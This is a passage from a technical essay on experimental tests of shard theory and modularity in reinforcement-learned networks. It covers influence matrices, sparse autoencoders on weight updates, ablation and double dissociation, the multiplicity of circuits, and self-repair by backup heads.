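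The result depended strongly on the learning rate. When all 64 problems had the same wrong answer, training at a rate of 0.001 raised the proportion of wrong answers by 2.8 percentage points, too little to distinguish from no change. Training at 0.003 raised it by 60 points. When each problem had its own wrong answer, the proportion fell at lower rates and rose at higher ones, but the same happened in policies with no shared weights, so coupling was not the cause.

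Halving the step of a single update tests whether the first-order formula describes its effect. A first-order effect halves, while an effect of curvature falls to a quarter. If a change of 0.10 falls to 0.05, the formula describes it well. If it falls to 0.03, 0.08 of the original 0.10 came from curvature. Steps can also be too small, because rounding hides small changes to 16-bit weights. Liu and colleagues converted theirs to 32-bit for this reason or a similar one. The steps should also be equally strong for every behaviour, for example with each scaled to improve its own behaviour by the same amount.

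Adam complicates the test because its running average carries gradients from earlier batches into the new update. To deal with this, an experimenter can use plain gradient descent, or make a second update from the same saved state with the reward set to zero and subtract the second update's effects from the first's.

Each behaviour needs its own prompts, because softmax makes the probabilities of all answers to one prompt sum to 1. Raising one answer's probability therefore lowers the combined probability of the others, even if separate parts of the network produce them. Changes in log-probability also depend on the starting probability. An answer with a probability of 0.99 can gain at most about 0.01 in log-probability, while one that goes from 0.01 to 0.02 gains 0.69. A better measure than log-probability alone is the difference between the log-probabilities of the answer and a fixed alternative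 to the same prompt. For single-token answers, this equals the difference between their logits, because taking the log of softmax subtracts the same amount from both.

Longer answers also show larger changes in log-probability, since it is summed over tokens. Researchers can divide the change by the answer's length or, as *Discern Truth from Falsehood* does for simplicity, follow only the first token. Rewards and penalties belong in separate matrices. According to *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, a penalty's effect on other examples depends partly on how severely it squeezes the probabilities of the penalised example.

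**Similarity between tasks.** Large entries are weak evidence of coupling if the behaviours were already alike. Zhu and colleagues, who found that updates for different subjects were nearly perpendicular, also tested each of their four models on all four subjects. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after training by reward on one subject.

| Trained on | Maths | Science | Logic | Code |
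|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 3.6 | 7.6 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Science | 1.2 | 13.6 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| Logic | 1.8 | 6.1 | 7.0 | 1.1 |
| Code | −0.4 | 3.8 | 3.0 | 2.8 |

Science scores improved whichever subject the model trained on, but training on science did little for the other subjects. Perhaps all four kinds of training taught something general that the science test needed, such as how to set out an answer. A run that rewards only the format of the answer would measure this effect, which could then be subtracted from each column. Many of the smaller entries are within the margin of error. The table also has no pair of clearly unrelated subjects, so it provides little evidence about whether there is one big circuit.

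Two tasks can be linked because their answers share words. In Li and colleagues' network, the gradients for a wrong answer shared by all the problems had an average cosine similarity of 0.29 between problems, compared with 0.03 for the correct answers. A good set of behaviours would therefore vary the wording and the task independently. For example, adding numbers and copying numbers can use nearly identical text, while adding in English and adding in French are the same task in different text. If influence follows the task more than the wording, this favours parts with specific functions.

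People are poor judges of which examples a network treats as similar. In *Empirical influence functions to understand the logic of fine-tuning*, Matelsky, Ungar and Kording (2024) trained networks on single examples and measured the effect on others. Ideally, training on one example would affect only a few others, with a weaker effect on those less similar in meaning. Neither simple image networks nor a modern language model behaved this way. This is some evidence for broad coupling, although it comes from supervised training. It also means that blocks drawn by hand may not match the network's own.

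The matrix also needs to be measured again as training goes on. Nguyen and colleagues studied language models learning maths from reward. At intervals, they measured how much an update changed the log-probabilities of the original model's answers to other problems. The changes grew during training, and correct answers to those problems became less likely. The models got better at solving problems on the first attempt, but after about 300 steps they were less likely than the original to solve a problem at least once in 256 attempts. A matrix measured only at the start of training would not have shown most of these effects.

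### Looking for shards in the updates

An influence matrix requires someone to choose the behaviours. In 2025 Jacob Drori proposed a way to identify candidate behaviours from the updates instead. Pope and Turner had defined a shard by the similar rewards that shaped it, but hadn't said what makes two rewards similar. Drori suggested comparing the weight changes that the rewards produce.

Drori would train a sparse autoencoder on weight updates from reinforcement learning instead of on a layer's activity. The autoencoder would learn a set of directions in weight space and reconstruct each update as a sum of a few of them. Updates that use the same direction count as similar and form a group, and one update can belong to several groups. Defining a shard as one of these directions makes shards measurable, though Drori describes the choices behind the definition as somewhat arbitrary.

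The practical obstacles Drori expects include the size of the updates and of the autoencoder. For a model with a billion 16-bit weights, 10,000 updates would fill 20 terabytes. To save memory, one could study only some of the weights, or train the autoencoder during the reinforcement learning and keep only the latest updates. The autoencoder would need a trillion weights to learn just 1,000 directions in the same model. An existing method called L3D reduces this number by storing directions in low-rank form. A rank-one direction for a 4,000 by 4,000 weight matrix takes 8,000 numbers instead of 16 million.

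The remaining obstacle is that it may be impossible to reconstruct an update from a reasonably small number of directions, such as 100. Drori is hopeful, partly because Mukherjee and colleagues found that reward changes few weights. That is weak support, since updates confined to a few weights could still differ every time, with no recurring directions. But failure to reconstruct the updates would also be the most interesting result the experiment could have. If no sparse description could be found for reward updates from many different behaviours, even with plenty of data and a well-trained autoencoder, that would cast serious doubt on shard theory in Drori's sense.

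*Gradient Atoms* (Rosser, 2026) does something close to this with supervised fine-tuning. Rosser calculated a separate gradient for each of the 5,000 examples used to train a 4-billion-parameter model with LoRA, and compressed each gradient to 6,800 numbers. A sparse method then learned 500 directions, called atoms, from the compressed gradients. Rosser scored each atom by the average cosine similarity between the full gradients of the 20 examples that used it most.

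Only 5 of the 500 atoms scored above 0.5. They corresponded to short factual questions, grammar correction, yes-or-no questions, simple arithmetic and sorting things into categories. Another 38 scored between 0.1 and 0.5, and Rosser regards most of the remaining 457 as noise or overly broad mixtures. So a few kinds of task have recognisable directions, but most of the atoms don't look like shards.

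Rosser also added atoms to the model's weights or subtracted them. One atom could raise the share of answers with bulleted lists from 33% to 94%, or reduce it to zero. Another stopped the model from asking for missing information, which it had done in half of its answers. These effects are large, but the tests measured only the behaviour each atom was supposed to control. To call an atom a separable part, one would also have to show that other behaviours stay the same.

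A version of the experiment for reward-based training would need that test and two more controls. First, researchers could calculate a separate update for each problem, because an ordinary update combines rewards for many answers and its directions may reflect which problems shared a batch. Second, they could add mixed tasks that fill the gaps between distinct kinds of task and see whether groups of similar gradients remain, because a dataset made up of distinct kinds will tend to produce such groups even in a tightly coupled network.

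### Removing parts chosen in advance

Of these tests, only ablation tests directly for separable parts. Researchers should specify the behaviours before they look for the parts. Otherwise they can search through many pairs of behaviours and report only the few that happen to separate.

The maze agent of Mini and colleagues would be a good subject because it is already known to pursue both cheese and the top-right corner. Researchers would find candidate parts for each behaviour in one set of mazes and test them for a double dissociation in another. They would try single neurons, rotated directions and pieces of the weights as the parts. If single neurons passed the test, that would support separable circuits. If only directions or pieces of the weights passed, that would support separate functions in shared neurons. If none passed, the one-big-circuit hypothesis would gain some support, though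 the search could have missed a separation that exists.

Shard theory predicts that behaviours become coupled when they regularly occur together. To test this, an experimenter could train two sets of agents on the same two activities, rewarding the activities together in one set and always apart in the other. If the networks are uniformly coupled, the two activities should be equally coupled in both sets.

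Each result needs two baselines. The first is to remove random parts of the same size, which shows how much damage any removal does. The second is to repeat the test on an untrained network, which shows how much separation comes from the architecture and the inputs. An untrained network has no behaviour to damage, so a final layer would first have to learn the task while the random weights stay fixed. If this network's parts separated as cleanly as the trained network's, training would not explain the separation.

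### Many circuits for one behaviour

A search for the circuit behind a behaviour assumes there is only one. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this assumption in networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. They ran each possible circuit with the rest of the network removed, and 85 circuits gave the right answer every time.

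These circuits also had an average of about 536 possible interpretations each, in which the neurons acted as consistent logic gates. The researchers then started instead from two different methods of computing the function and looked for neurons that behaved like the steps of each. Both methods fitted the network perfectly, in 159 ways altogether. These explanations are incompatible, so they can't all describe how the network works, yet they all pass the usual tests.

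As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. The number fell when Méloux and colleagues trained a network on up to four functions at once, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. A large policy with thousands of behaviours might therefore have fewer explanations for each, but nobody can count them in a network that large.

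When researchers judge modularity by comparing the circuits for two behaviours, the result can depend on which circuits the search finds. Suppose either of two circuits fully reproduces one behaviour, the first made of neurons 1 and 2 and the second of neurons 3 and 4, and another behaviour needs neurons 3 and 4. The measured overlap between the two behaviours is zero if the search finds the first circuit and complete if it finds the second. To control for this, researchers can run several searches with different methods and starting points, and trust only conclusions that hold for all of them.

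Removing parts from the whole network is a safer test than running a circuit alone. It can show a double dissociation, where removing one part reliably harms one behaviour but not the other, and removing a different part does the reverse. One such division of the network is enough, even if other divisions exist, so the test doesn't depend on finding a single true explanation.

### Coordinates that create a separation

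A flexible enough set of coordinates can separate things that the network doesn't. With 256 neurons and 200 training examples, a linear map can usually match any labels, including random ones. Testing the map on new examples catches the simplest version of this error. Subtler versions can survive that test, so researchers should also run the same search on cases where it should find no separation.

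Saha and colleagues use random maps and shuffled answers as baselines. Shuffling is fairer, because a map trained on shuffled answers has had the same chance as the real one to exploit accidents in the data. This matters because, for the recurrent networks with 11 tasks, they saved the map at intervals during training and kept the version that looked most selective, so any baseline should get the same advantage.

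They also tried to separate two functions that cannot be independent. Using handwritten digits in 100 styles, they looked for one block of coordinates that encoded an image's exact content and another that encoded which digit it showed. Since the content determines the digit, no separation is possible, and the method found none. It did separate content from style in the same images. Every study of this kind should include a pair of functions that cannot be separated. It is also worth varying the size of the blocks. For photographs, the separation held for a wide range of sizes as long as neither block took up more than about 40% of the coordinates.

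### Parts that cover for each other

Another pitfall is self-repair, in which other parts take over from one that is removed, as the backup heads in GPT-2 small did. Suppose one head adds 2 to the score of the right answer and a backup adds 0.2. If removing the first head raises the backup's contribution to 1.7, the total falls from 2.2 to 1.7, so the first head seems to have contributed only 0.5.

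Self-repair doesn't require a backup component, because many transformers rescale the residual stream to a standard length before each layer processes it. If the stream consists of two perpendicular signals of strength 3 and 4, its length is 5, and after rescaling to length 1 the signals are 0.6 and 0.8. Removing the stronger signal leaves a stream of length 3, so rescaling now brings the weaker signal to 1 instead of 0.6. This makes it two-thirds stronger, although nothing in the network has detected the damage.

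Backup components can bias a double dissociation in either direction. If only behaviour A uses a part, but a backup takes over when that part is removed, the removal hardly harms A and the network looks less modular than it is. If A and B share a part but only B has a backup for it, removing the part seems to harm A alone, and the network looks more modular than it is.

To measure what the part itself contributed, researchers can remove it while holding the other heads, the neurons and the rescaling at their original values. In the example, the score then falls by the full 2. They can also remove the part and its suspected backup separately and together. Removing the backup alone lowers the score by 0.2 and removing the first head alone lowers it by 0.5, but removing both lowers it by 2.2. That is far more than the 0.7 expected from adding the separate drops, which shows that the backup exists.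 Researchers can then treat the pair as a single part in the dissociation test.
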